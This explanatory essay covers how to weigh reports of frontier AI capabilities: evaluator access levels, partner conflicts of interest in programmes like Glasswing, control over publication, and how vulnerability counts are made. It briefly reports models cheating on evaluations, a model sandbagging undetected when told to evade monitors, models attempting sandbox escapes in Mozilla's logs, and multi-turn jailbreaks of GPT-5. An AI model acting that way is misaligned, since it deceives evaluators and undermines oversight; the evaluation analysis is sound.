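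Models sometimes fail because the task is faulty. METR's staff read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR points out that this correction is biased upwards, since its staff looked for faults only in tasks that the model had failed. Even so, a low score is much better evidence of a weak model when the tester has made these checks.

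### What the tester could see

An outside evaluator may not know the best way to use a new model, so it helps if the developer shares what it knows. For GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically. It also said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR didn't verify these statements and assumed they were true. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), similar answers about GPT‑5 had made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This seems reasonable, but it means an independent evaluator's conclusion about what a model can't do may rest partly on the developer's word.

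A tester who can also read the model's reasoning can often tell whether the model failed because it refused, got stuck or deliberately did badly (*sandbagging*). METR used AI to review GPT‑5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging is becoming a less dependable check. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra was less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. But if Astra fails a test and its reasoning looks innocent, readers should be less sure that it was trying than they would be with an earlier model.

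### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these conditions into three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, *black-box* access, the evaluator can send requests to the model and read its responses. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and *white-box* access gives a full view. Each level includes everything in the one before.

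| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Requests and answers, reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters switched off | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
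| AL2 (grey-box) | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full view of the model's internal states, and retraining towards any goal the evaluator sets | Full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data, the design of the harness | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the test |

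At AL1, an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones it picks. AL2 reduces this problem because an evaluator can see that the model gave a dangerous answer a probability of, say, one in 1,000 without waiting for that answer to appear. Retraining can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. At AL3, evaluators can look for such abilities by examining or altering the model's internal states. The evidence for this comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

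Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match three standards in the EU code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but accept that the code is open to interpretation. They also think that developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the balance between access and security among the questions on which experts have reached no consensus.

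The labels are not yet standard either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. If a report lists only "AL1 access", readers cannot tell whether the tester could read the model's reasoning.

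In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute published what it had learned from eight developers about outside testing of their models. Four of them gave details of the deepest access they had allowed:

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT‑5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only model without filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off |
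| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only model without filters |
| Z.ai, GLM‑4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only model without filters |

All of this is black-box access. Google DeepMind and xAI, which reported the longest periods, didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check their answers. xAI's answer also conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' view that no developer appears to have allowed more than 20 business days. xAI did say that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests, which removes a common doubt about such testing. The institute recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

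### Partners' conditions and evaluators' conditions

Partners often have more time than evaluators. Many Glasswing members, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview for months. Partners can also adapt a harness to their own code, rerun whatever failed, and ask the engineers who wrote the code whether a reported flaw is real. They may also have more people. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts attack several checkpoints of GPT‑5 over several weeks.

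Evaluators mostly have days or weeks and a fixed set of tasks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a concern that developers who choose the assessor and define the scope may also push the work towards quick, quantitative methods. But fixed tasks allow comparisons between models, so METR could report that the time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT‑5 to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max.

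A partner's failure can therefore be more informative than an evaluator's. If a skilled security team spent three months testing its own software with a new model and found nothing, that would be serious evidence against the model's ability, unless the software had few flaws left to find. However, a partner can have access for months and do little testing, as when a bank gives the model to two busy analysts for a quarter. A partner may also stop once the model is useful, without trying to find the limit of what it can do.

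Who ran the model also matters. Mozilla's own engineers produced the count of 271 Firefox flaws in April. In November, OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 more, which Mozilla rated as high severity. The OpenAI researchers presumably knew the model better than any customer would, so another company shouldn't expect the same results from its own staff.

### Questions to ask of a report

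A reader should look for answers to the questions below before interpreting a result. If a report doesn't answer one of them, the cautious approach is to assume whichever answer makes the result less informative. That assumption differs between successes and failures.

| Question | If a report of success doesn't say, assume | If a report of failure doesn't say, assume |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the tester use? | The released version may behave differently | The released version may be stronger |
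| Were the safeguards on? | They were off or loosened, so ordinary users will get less | They were on, and the model may have refused |
| How long did people actually work on it? | Long enough that a quick trial may not repeat the result | A week or less |
| How many attempts did the model get, and with what computing budget? | Many attempts, so success may be rare or expensive | Few attempts, and too small a budget |
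| Whose harness was it, and who ran it? | Experts using a harness built for the job | People new to the model using a general-purpose harness |
| What did the developer tell the tester? | It gave help that other users won't get | It didn't pass on the techniques that work best |
| Did anyone read the reasoning and check the output? | Nobody has ruled out cheating or false positives | Nobody knows why the model failed |

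## What the partner stands to gain, and who decides what is published

A partner with months of access, loosened safeguards and a good harness can still write a misleading report if it has a reason to. It may own part of the developer, get free usage, want early access to the next model, or sell security products. Many of the companies that have tested unreleased models have more than one of these interests.

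### Investment in the developer

Before OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked the model by hand and with an automated tool, in almost a million conversations covering 18 kinds of harm. OpenAI reported in the GPT‑5 system card that Microsoft had concluded the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so miclchen doesn't count it as an independent third party.

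Within five days of the launch, SPLX, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, reached a very different verdict. According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the default version of GPT‑5, which scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. SPLX's chief technology officer called the model "terrible" and thought OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry.

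Microsoft and SPLX tested GPT‑5 for different things, so their different results don't show that Microsoft's investment biased its judgement. Microsoft compared GPT‑5 with OpenAI's older models, mostly on whether it would produce harmful material. SPLX tested whether a business could safely use the model with no special instructions, and the scores improved a lot once SPLX added some. SPLX also has an interest in bad scores, because its customers are companies that worry about their AI systems.

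Microsoft's findings weren't all favourable either. It said that tailored attacks spread over several messages occasionally worked, and that GPT‑5 could get better at recognising users in distress. Within a week of the launch, the security firm NeuralTrust said it had got past the model's safeguards, also using an attack spread over several messages. This would have surprised someone who knew only Microsoft's headline verdict, because the warning was in the caveats.

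Project Glasswing has more of these ties. Anthropic (2026) named JPMorganChase, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the investors in a $30 billion funding round it announced in February, two months before the programme began. Amazon and Google had invested earlier. So at least five of the eleven launch partners, counting Amazon Web Services as Amazon, had invested in the company whose model they were testing.

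In early June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14%, worth about $135 billion. Amazon didn't disclose its percentage, and outside estimates ranged from the mid to the high teens. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. In November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), it disclosed that Amazon would own 14.7% after the sale and Google 13.7%. Amazon could increase its stake to 23.8% by converting loan notes into shares. Broadcom, another launch partner, joined Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and three other suppliers in agreeing to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock.

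At June's valuation, a rise of a tenth of one percent in Anthropic's value would have added about $135 million to Google's stake, more than all the free usage Anthropic offered to the whole of Glasswing. Nobody has shown that a partner's blog post can move the valuation by that much, and the engineers who test software may never think about the stake. But a company's lawyers and press office, who usually see a public statement before it goes out, probably will.

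Some investors also have reasons to hold back praise. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, but also sell rival AI. A Google executive who calls Claude the best model for security work is helping a competitor as well as an investment. The two interests may partly cancel out, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

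### Free usage, future access and products to sell

Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations had shared them equally. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those three partners could earn money when other partners used the model.

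Two million dollars is a small sum for Apple or JPMorganChase, but not for a charity that maintains free software. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation, which was a launch partner, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The recipients may well have praised the model without the money, but it would be awkward for them to publish a harsh review after accepting it.

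Continued access is probably worth more to most partners than credits. On June 9, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing a model called Fable 5 to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Partners who were in the programme in April therefore got the next restricted model in June. A company that defends banks or power stations would be very reluctant to lose that place to a competitor. Every partner knows that Anthropic chooses who gets access, so this matters even if Anthropic never threatens anyone.

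Security companies have a further interest, because they sell more when customers are worried. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, Anthony Grieco, wrote that Cisco had been testing its products with Mythos Preview and other AI tools, and that the results had been "illuminating". He gave no figures, but said that attackers would soon have the same capabilities, that every organisation could expect growing pressure from AI-enabled threats, and that Cisco was speeding up development of products to defend against them. All of this may be true, but Cisco would have had good commercial reasons to write the same post about a less capable model.

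The table lists the main known interests of ten of the eleven Glasswing launch partners. It omits Apple, as well as the free usage and early access that all eleven received.

| Launch partner | Interest in Anthropic's success, or in customers' worry about attacks |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Its parent, Amazon, owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and resells its models, but also sells rival AI |
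| Google | Owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and resells its models, but also sells rival AI |
| Microsoft | Invests in Anthropic and resells its models, but is also OpenAI's largest investor |
| NVIDIA | Invests in Anthropic and makes some of the chips it uses |
| JPMorganChase | Invested in February 2026 |
| Broadcom | Supplies Anthropic, and agreed in November 2026 to buy its shares |
| Linux Foundation | Passed on $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations |
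| Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Sell security products |

These interests distort a report in different ways. An investor gains if readers think the model is powerful and safe, while a security vendor gains if they think it is powerful and dangerous. Both gain from exaggerating what the model can do, so their agreement that it is extraordinary is weaker evidence than it seems. When they disagree about whether its safeguards work, each is making the claim that benefits it, and only the details of their tests can settle the question.

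### Quotations in launch announcements

Customer quotations in launch announcements are the least informative partner evidence, because the developer decides whom to ask and which answers to print. It usually has many answers to choose from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model.

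Anthropic's February funding announcement quotes two investors, one of whom calls the company "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". A sensible reader wouldn't treat this as evidence about Claude, because the page is plainly about people who have just invested in Anthropic. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic introduced its partners' statements with "This is what they've found", which makes them sound like test results, although several of the partners were also investors.

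A quotation deserves more weight if it includes a claim that could turn out to be false, such as the number of flaws found in a named product or the time a particular job took, and readers can ignore one that contains only adjectives.

### Who can stop a report

Quartz reports that Glasswing's original policy required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes confidentiality agreements that Anthropic made users sign. But *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections in their contracts. Partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive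 findings, and they worried that attackers would single them out.

These contracts don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which side asked for which terms. This makes little difference to readers, because they can't see an unpublished result regardless of who wanted it withheld.

In mid-May, Anthropic loosened its rules, generally letting partners disclose their involvement and publish their findings if they followed the usual conventions for disclosing flaws. A partner's silence in April is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model worked. Silence since the summer is a slightly worse sign, because partners have mostly been free to speak. Cisco and Mozilla both published in April, presumably with Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic may have had some power to filter the earliest reports.

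OpenAI's terms are easier to examine, because OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. An assessor may publish research for non-commercial purposes if the work reveals nothing confidential and is "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI says it reviews these publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, but the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval.

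Another clause makes confidential anything an assessor creates or discovers by using a "non-public" model, meaning a version OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Assessors often test early checkpoints that are never released, so their results stay confidential even after the public has the finished model, unless OpenAI approves publication. The terms of the contract are confidential too, so an assessor who signed it couldn't simply show it to a sceptical reader. An excerpt from what seems to be another agreement is somewhat looser and lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, though not for trade secrets.

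In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that evaluators can publish without approval if they rerun their tests on the released model. It also said it shows evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them, but has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Another developer in the survey said it had committed in advance to reproducing an independently written report without redactions. That is much better for readers, but the developer wouldn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check whether it kept the promise.

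These OpenAI terms all apply to assessors. A customer who tries a model early may have signed stricter or looser terms, so it's worth asking whoever wrote a partner report whether the developer saw the text first and could have blocked it. If so, the absence of criticism means little, but any criticism that appears is more believable because the developer chose not to block it. Microsoft's remark about users in distress is an example, although OpenAI had less reason to object because it had already found the same weakness itself.

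Payment terms give only a little protection. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free usage, which some decline on principle, and says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

Whatever the contract terms, partners also hold back details of unpatched flaws, which may be why Cisco gave no figures in April. A vague early post therefore doesn't mean the partner found nothing, and it makes sense to check again some months later, when the partner's security notices should show what it fixed. If nothing more specific has appeared by then, the post deserves very little weight.

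### Reports that cost the partner something

Partners also have reasons to be honest, and some reports can hurt the reputation of the partner that publishes them. When Mozilla announced that it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, it also admitted that the browser had contained them. Competitors could quote the number, and users could wonder what else was wrong. A company that only wanted to please Anthropic could have avoided that risk by praising the model in general terms, as others did. Mozilla is therefore very unlikely to have invented hundreds of defects in its own main product.

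Anyone can also check Mozilla's claim against Firefox's public source code by comparing the new version with the old one. If most of the fixes had been trivial, outside researchers would have had a good chance of noticing, and Mozilla's security team would have lost standing with the people whose opinion matters most to it. A similar count from a company that keeps its code secret deserves somewhat less confidence, because its patches are harder to examine.

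Admitting the flaws made Mozilla look bad, but crediting a remarkable new model with finding them did not. If anything, the credit helped, because a company that has missed hundreds of flaws for years looks better if finding them took an AI as good as the world's best researchers than if a competent team with an ordinary tool could have done it. Mozilla also presented the news as a triumph for defenders, which repaired some of the damage from the admission. The announcement is therefore strong evidence that the flaws existed, but weaker evidence that only a model like Mythos Preview could have found them.

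Concern for its reputation limits a partner's praise most when readers can soon try the model themselves. Microsoft knew that anyone could test GPT‑5 once it was released, and outsiders were disputing Microsoft's verdict within days. The early Glasswing partners faced less risk of being contradicted, because hardly anyone outside the programme could use Mythos Preview. A security company that values its reputation will still be careful, but readers have to take more of its report on trust.

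### How far such ties distort results in other fields

Nobody has measured how much these interests change what partners say about AI models. Researchers in other fields have studied similar ties for decades, and medicine has the largest body of evidence.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the main findings. A ratio of 1.27 means the outcome was 27% more common in sponsored studies.

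| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product appears to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

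Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The studies compared were also ones that companies chose to sponsor and ones they didn't, so part of the gap could arise because companies fund products that really are better. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to bias.

Sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the standard checks of method, and better on blinding, yet they favoured the sponsor more often. A careful description of methods in a partner's report is therefore welcome, but it doesn't show that the partner's interests had no effect. The weaker agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies suggests reading what the partner counted or measured before reading its executives' interpretation.

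A bias of this size would make reports less reliable, but not useless. Among 1,000 claims about models, suppose 300 are true. As in the earlier examples, testers without ties have a 0.8 chance of reporting favourably on a true claim and a 0.1 chance on a false one. They therefore report favourably on 240 true claims and 70 false ones, so 77% of their favourable reports are right. If ties increase the number of favourable reports by 27%, from 310 to about 394, and all the extra reports concern false claims, 61% are right. This drop is much smaller than the one that occurs when a developer picks one report out of 50.

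The effect for AI partners could be larger than this. Drug trials usually follow a written plan and compare the product with something else, whereas a partner can decide what to count after seeing the results. But a software flaw is either there or not, which leaves less room for interpretation than a patient's symptoms do.

Evidence from India shows how large the distortion can become when nobody checks. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. In a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent a technical agency to remeasure a random 20% of readings, and in the second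 year tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, that rate fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

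Under the old system, auditors needed qualifications, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, factories could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor and how much came from the spot checks. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. However, they cite a study of credit ratings that suggests who pays matters. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

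The 29% figure doesn't apply directly to AI partners. Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the factories they audited, while Cisco and JPMorganChase could stay in business without Anthropic's approval. Partners also benefit from accurate results, since a bank that believes a false report about its own security may be harmed later. The experiment is more relevant to small assessors that depend on developers for access and income.

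The same people reported differently when their incentives and the chance of a check changed, and that finding does carry over to partners. A partner's good name is therefore not enough, and a reader should find out whether anyone could have caught the partner exaggerating. For a count of flaws in released software, readers can do a small version of the spot check themselves by picking a few flaws at random from the public record, looking up the patches, and seeing whether the flaws were as serious as the partner said.

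## Reading the vulnerability counts that partner firms report

Readers can look up a few patches to check that the flaws a partner reported were real, but to judge whether 271 is a lot, they need to know what the partner counted as a flaw, who confirmed each one and how severe it was. They also need to know how much code the team searched and how much time and effort it put in. Two partners with equally good results could easily publish numbers that differ by a factor of ten.

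### Mozilla's two counts

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model found its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time staff had checked and filed that one, the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, checked or not, and Anthropic sent 112 reports. These led Mozilla to fix more than 100 bugs, but according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), only 22 of them were security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. A headline about the same two weeks of work could therefore cite 112 reports, 22 security flaws or 14 high-severity flaws.

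Mozilla announced in April that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities but didn't say how severe they were, so people began to guess. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that the security advisory for Firefox 150 listed only 41 CVE entries, and that just three credited Anthropic's staff and Claude. It also cited SecurityWeek's suggestion that most of the other flaws were minor or out of attackers' reach.

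This guess was reasonable but wrong. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* listed 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

The number of CVEs is small because of how Mozilla keeps its records. Mozilla gives each flaw reported by an outsider its own entry but bundles the flaws its own staff find. The Mozilla (2026) advisory for Firefox 150 lists three bundles, of 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla's engineers ran Mythos Preview themselves, so its findings went into the bundles under the engineers' names. The three entries that credit Claude cover flaws that Anthropic's staff had reported a couple of months earlier, and they aren't part of the 271. The bundles hold 316 bugs rather than 271 because Mozilla's staff were also finding flaws with other AI models, by hand and by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of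 odd inputs until it crashes.

CVE counts can therefore badly understate what a company has fixed. Garrity found in *The First CVE Wave* that Mozilla's CVE count had risen by about 157% so far in 2026. Mozilla's security fixes rose much faster, to 423 in April 2026 from a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The 180 flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity are ones that looked dangerous, and nobody knows how many of them an attacker could really have used. Mozilla rates a flaw as high if normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger it. It usually judges this from the way the program crashes, for example by using memory that it has already released, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort. It doesn't generally write an exploit to check, which is sensible for a team that wants to spend its time on fixes. Even a usable flaw would rarely be enough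 on its own because, as with the V8 flaw in Chrome, an attacker would generally need another to escape the browser's walled-off *sandbox*.

Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months after a fix, but it opened 12 of them early so that outsiders could judge their quality. One describes a 20-year-old flaw in code for transforming documents. Another describes a tiny web page whose table of more than 65,535 rows overflowed a counter, a bug that fuzzing had missed for years. Mozilla admits that its selection was somewhat arbitrary, so the 12 reports are not a representative sample of what AI models found. Mozilla also reported seeing in its logs that the models repeatedly tried and failed to escape the sandbox by a route it had closed some time before.

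### What a twelvefold increase can mean

The second count, 271, is about 12 times the first, 22. Minor flaws don't account for the increase, because the count of high-severity flaws alone rose about 13-fold, from 14 to 180. Anthropic cites the increase as evidence of Mythos Preview's performance. But the two searches differed in almost every respect that Mozilla and Anthropic have described, and some important details are missing.

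| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran it | Anthropic's staff | Mozilla's engineers |
| Security flaws | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 | 180 |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Not stated |
| Time spent searching | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Computing cost of the search | Not stated | Not stated |
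| Harness | Anthropic's own tools for checking the model's work | Mozilla's own, built on its fuzzing system |

Mozilla attributes its improved results both to more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at using them. Its early experiments with older models such as GPT‑4 had produced too many false positives to be practical. A new harness made the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, which eliminated most speculative findings. Mozilla first tuned the harness with Opus 4.6, working closely with the engineers who had to fix the bugs. It then ran many copies at once, each searching a particular file. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

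If the better harness would have doubled the number of flaws Opus 4.6 found, and a longer and wider search would have tripled it, together they account for a factor of six in the ratio of 12, and the new model for only a factor of two. However, the first search had already removed some of the easiest flaws. If that halved what was left for the second search to find, the new model accounts for a factor of four. The doubling, tripling and halving are invented, because no one has published real figures. A ratio of 12 could come from a model that is twice as good as its predecessor or from one that is more than ten times as good.

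Mozilla's figures for April don't settle the matter either. Of the 423 fixes, 271 were for the announced Mythos Preview findings and 41 came from outsiders. The other 111 were split roughly equally among Mythos Preview's findings in other releases, other models in the same harness, and older techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found around 308 flaws and the other models around 37. But Mozilla doesn't say how long it ran each model, and it may have almost stopped using the others once it had a better one.

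For a software company considering building a similar system, the ratio is still excellent evidence of what a new model, a good harness and a lot of work can achieve together.

### Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on its own code. On May 22, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic cited Cloudflare as a partner whose rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold, but didn't give the company's earlier rate.

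Cloudflare's own post, published four days earlier, includes none of these figures. It describes running the model on more than fifty repositories (separate collections of code) and explains at length how the work was organised, but gives no bug count, severities or false positive rate. The two accounts don't conflict, and Cloudflare may have been happy for Anthropic to publish the numbers. Still, a reader who cites the 2,000 is citing Anthropic's summary of Cloudflare's findings.

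Cloudflare's description of its harness shows why the missing details matter. The company set the harness to over-report so that it would miss fewer flaws. A second AI agent then tries to disprove each finding, and a later step merges reports that have the same cause. For flaws in shared code, another agent checks whether an attacker could reach them from outside. Suppose the first step produces 10,000 suspected flaws, 3,000 survive the second agent, 2,000 remain after merging, and an attacker could reach 500 of those. A firm could honestly report any of these four numbers as the number of bugs it found.

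The false positive rate also depends on when Cloudflare measured it. It will be high for the first agent's raw output and much lower after the checks. Cloudflare also saw more false positives in C and C++ code, so two companies that use different programming languages could get different rates from the same model. Human testers usually check a flaw before they report it, so a fair comparison with them would use the model's findings after checking.

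One fifth of Cloudflare's bugs were rated high or critical, compared with two thirds of Mozilla's. This doesn't show that the model found less serious problems at Cloudflare, because the two firms may have counted different things. Mozilla counted only security flaws and gave a high rating to anything that crashed in a worrying way. Anthropic calls Cloudflare's 2,000 findings "bugs", and many may have had little to do with security.

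### Palo Alto Networks' 75 issues

Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (April 2026) called the newest models "extraordinarily capable" at finding vulnerabilities. According to Digital Today, the company said in early May that three weeks of AI-assisted analysis had matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which human experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. An outsider can't check this claim without knowing what a year of such testing normally finds.

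The May update to the guide was more specific. After a first full scan of more than 130 products, the company had published 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues. It usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month.

Reports on this scan gave different ratios. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the 75 issues with the number the company usually finds in a month. Digital Today put that usual number at five to ten, which would make the ratio between 7.5 and 15. Anthropic wrote that the release had "over five times as many patches as usual", which fits a comparison of 26 CVEs with fewer than five. These ratios can all be correct because they are based on different counts.

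They also all compare a new tool's first scan to an ordinary month. Flaws build up in software for years, and a first scan finds many of the old ones together. Suppose a piece of software has 100 hidden flaws and gains five new ones each month. A tool that finds 75 of them in its first month looks 15 times better than one that finds five. But once the old flaws run out, even a perfect tool can find only the five added each month. The company's rescans, which it had already begun in May, will therefore be better evidence of the lasting benefit than its first scan.

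The 75 issues also came from more than one model. Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and said that different models found different flaws. It credited AI models with most of the findings, so some came from other methods.

Customers run many of the company's products themselves and need to know about patches, so outsiders can compare its claims with its public advisories. The blog flyingpenguin, which is openly hostile to Project Glasswing, did this and found 23 CVEs, not the 26 the company had claimed. Five numbers in the sequence led to missing pages, which may explain the difference. The company had rated three of the 23 as high severity, 19 as medium and one as low. Some were useful only to an attacker who already had an administrator's login or access to the machine. Three were in a product line that came from CyberArk, although the company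 had said its count excluded CyberArk.

These errors, if they are errors, are fairly small. The severities are more important, because readers of a headline about 75 vulnerabilities would probably not expect only three of the public entries to be rated high.

The blog also mentions a critical flaw in the company's firewalls that attackers had been exploiting since April. Palo Alto Networks disclosed it on May 5 and didn't credit AI with finding it. The blog concludes that the AI scan missed the flaw, but the scan may not have reached that code before the attackers did. Either way, a count leaves out whatever the model didn't find, and this flaw was more dangerous than anything in the company's count.

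### More than ten thousand across all partners

The largest number in Anthropic's May update is a total of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That would average roughly 200 for each of about 50 partners. The update's opening credits both Anthropic and its partners with finding them, but a later passage credits only the partners.

It also omits who rated the severity of the partners' findings and whether a person confirmed each one. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the high or critical ratings they checked. If the model also rated the partners' findings, and did so about as accurately, reviewers would agree with around 6,200 of the ten thousand ratings. If the partners' security teams did the rating, this discount isn't needed, but the total would combine ratings made on different scales.

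Very little of the total can be traced to a named organisation. Mozilla's 180 high-severity flaws, Cloudflare's 400 and the three in Palo Alto Networks' public entries make up less than 6% of it, even if Anthropic included all three companies. Anthropic also said that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, but Palo Alto Networks reported only 75 issues of any severity. It may be one of the exceptions, or it may have found more in its cloud services, which it can fix without telling the public.

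Researchers have searched public records for the vulnerabilities that partners report. In mid-April, the security company VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing. The programme had begun about a week earlier, so the low number isn't surprising. By August, the scarcity of attributed CVEs was harder to explain. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), the host and VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity asked why the Glasswing vulnerabilities weren't appearing in the data when they should have been going public by then.

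Record-keeping probably explains part of the lack of public entries. All 271 of Mozilla's flaws are in bundles that name only Mozilla's staff, so a search for "Anthropic" or "Glasswing" would miss them all. Other partners may also have fixed flaws in cloud services or internal software that never get a CVE. The lack of public entries is therefore only weak evidence that the flaws don't exist, but it means outsiders can't confirm the total.

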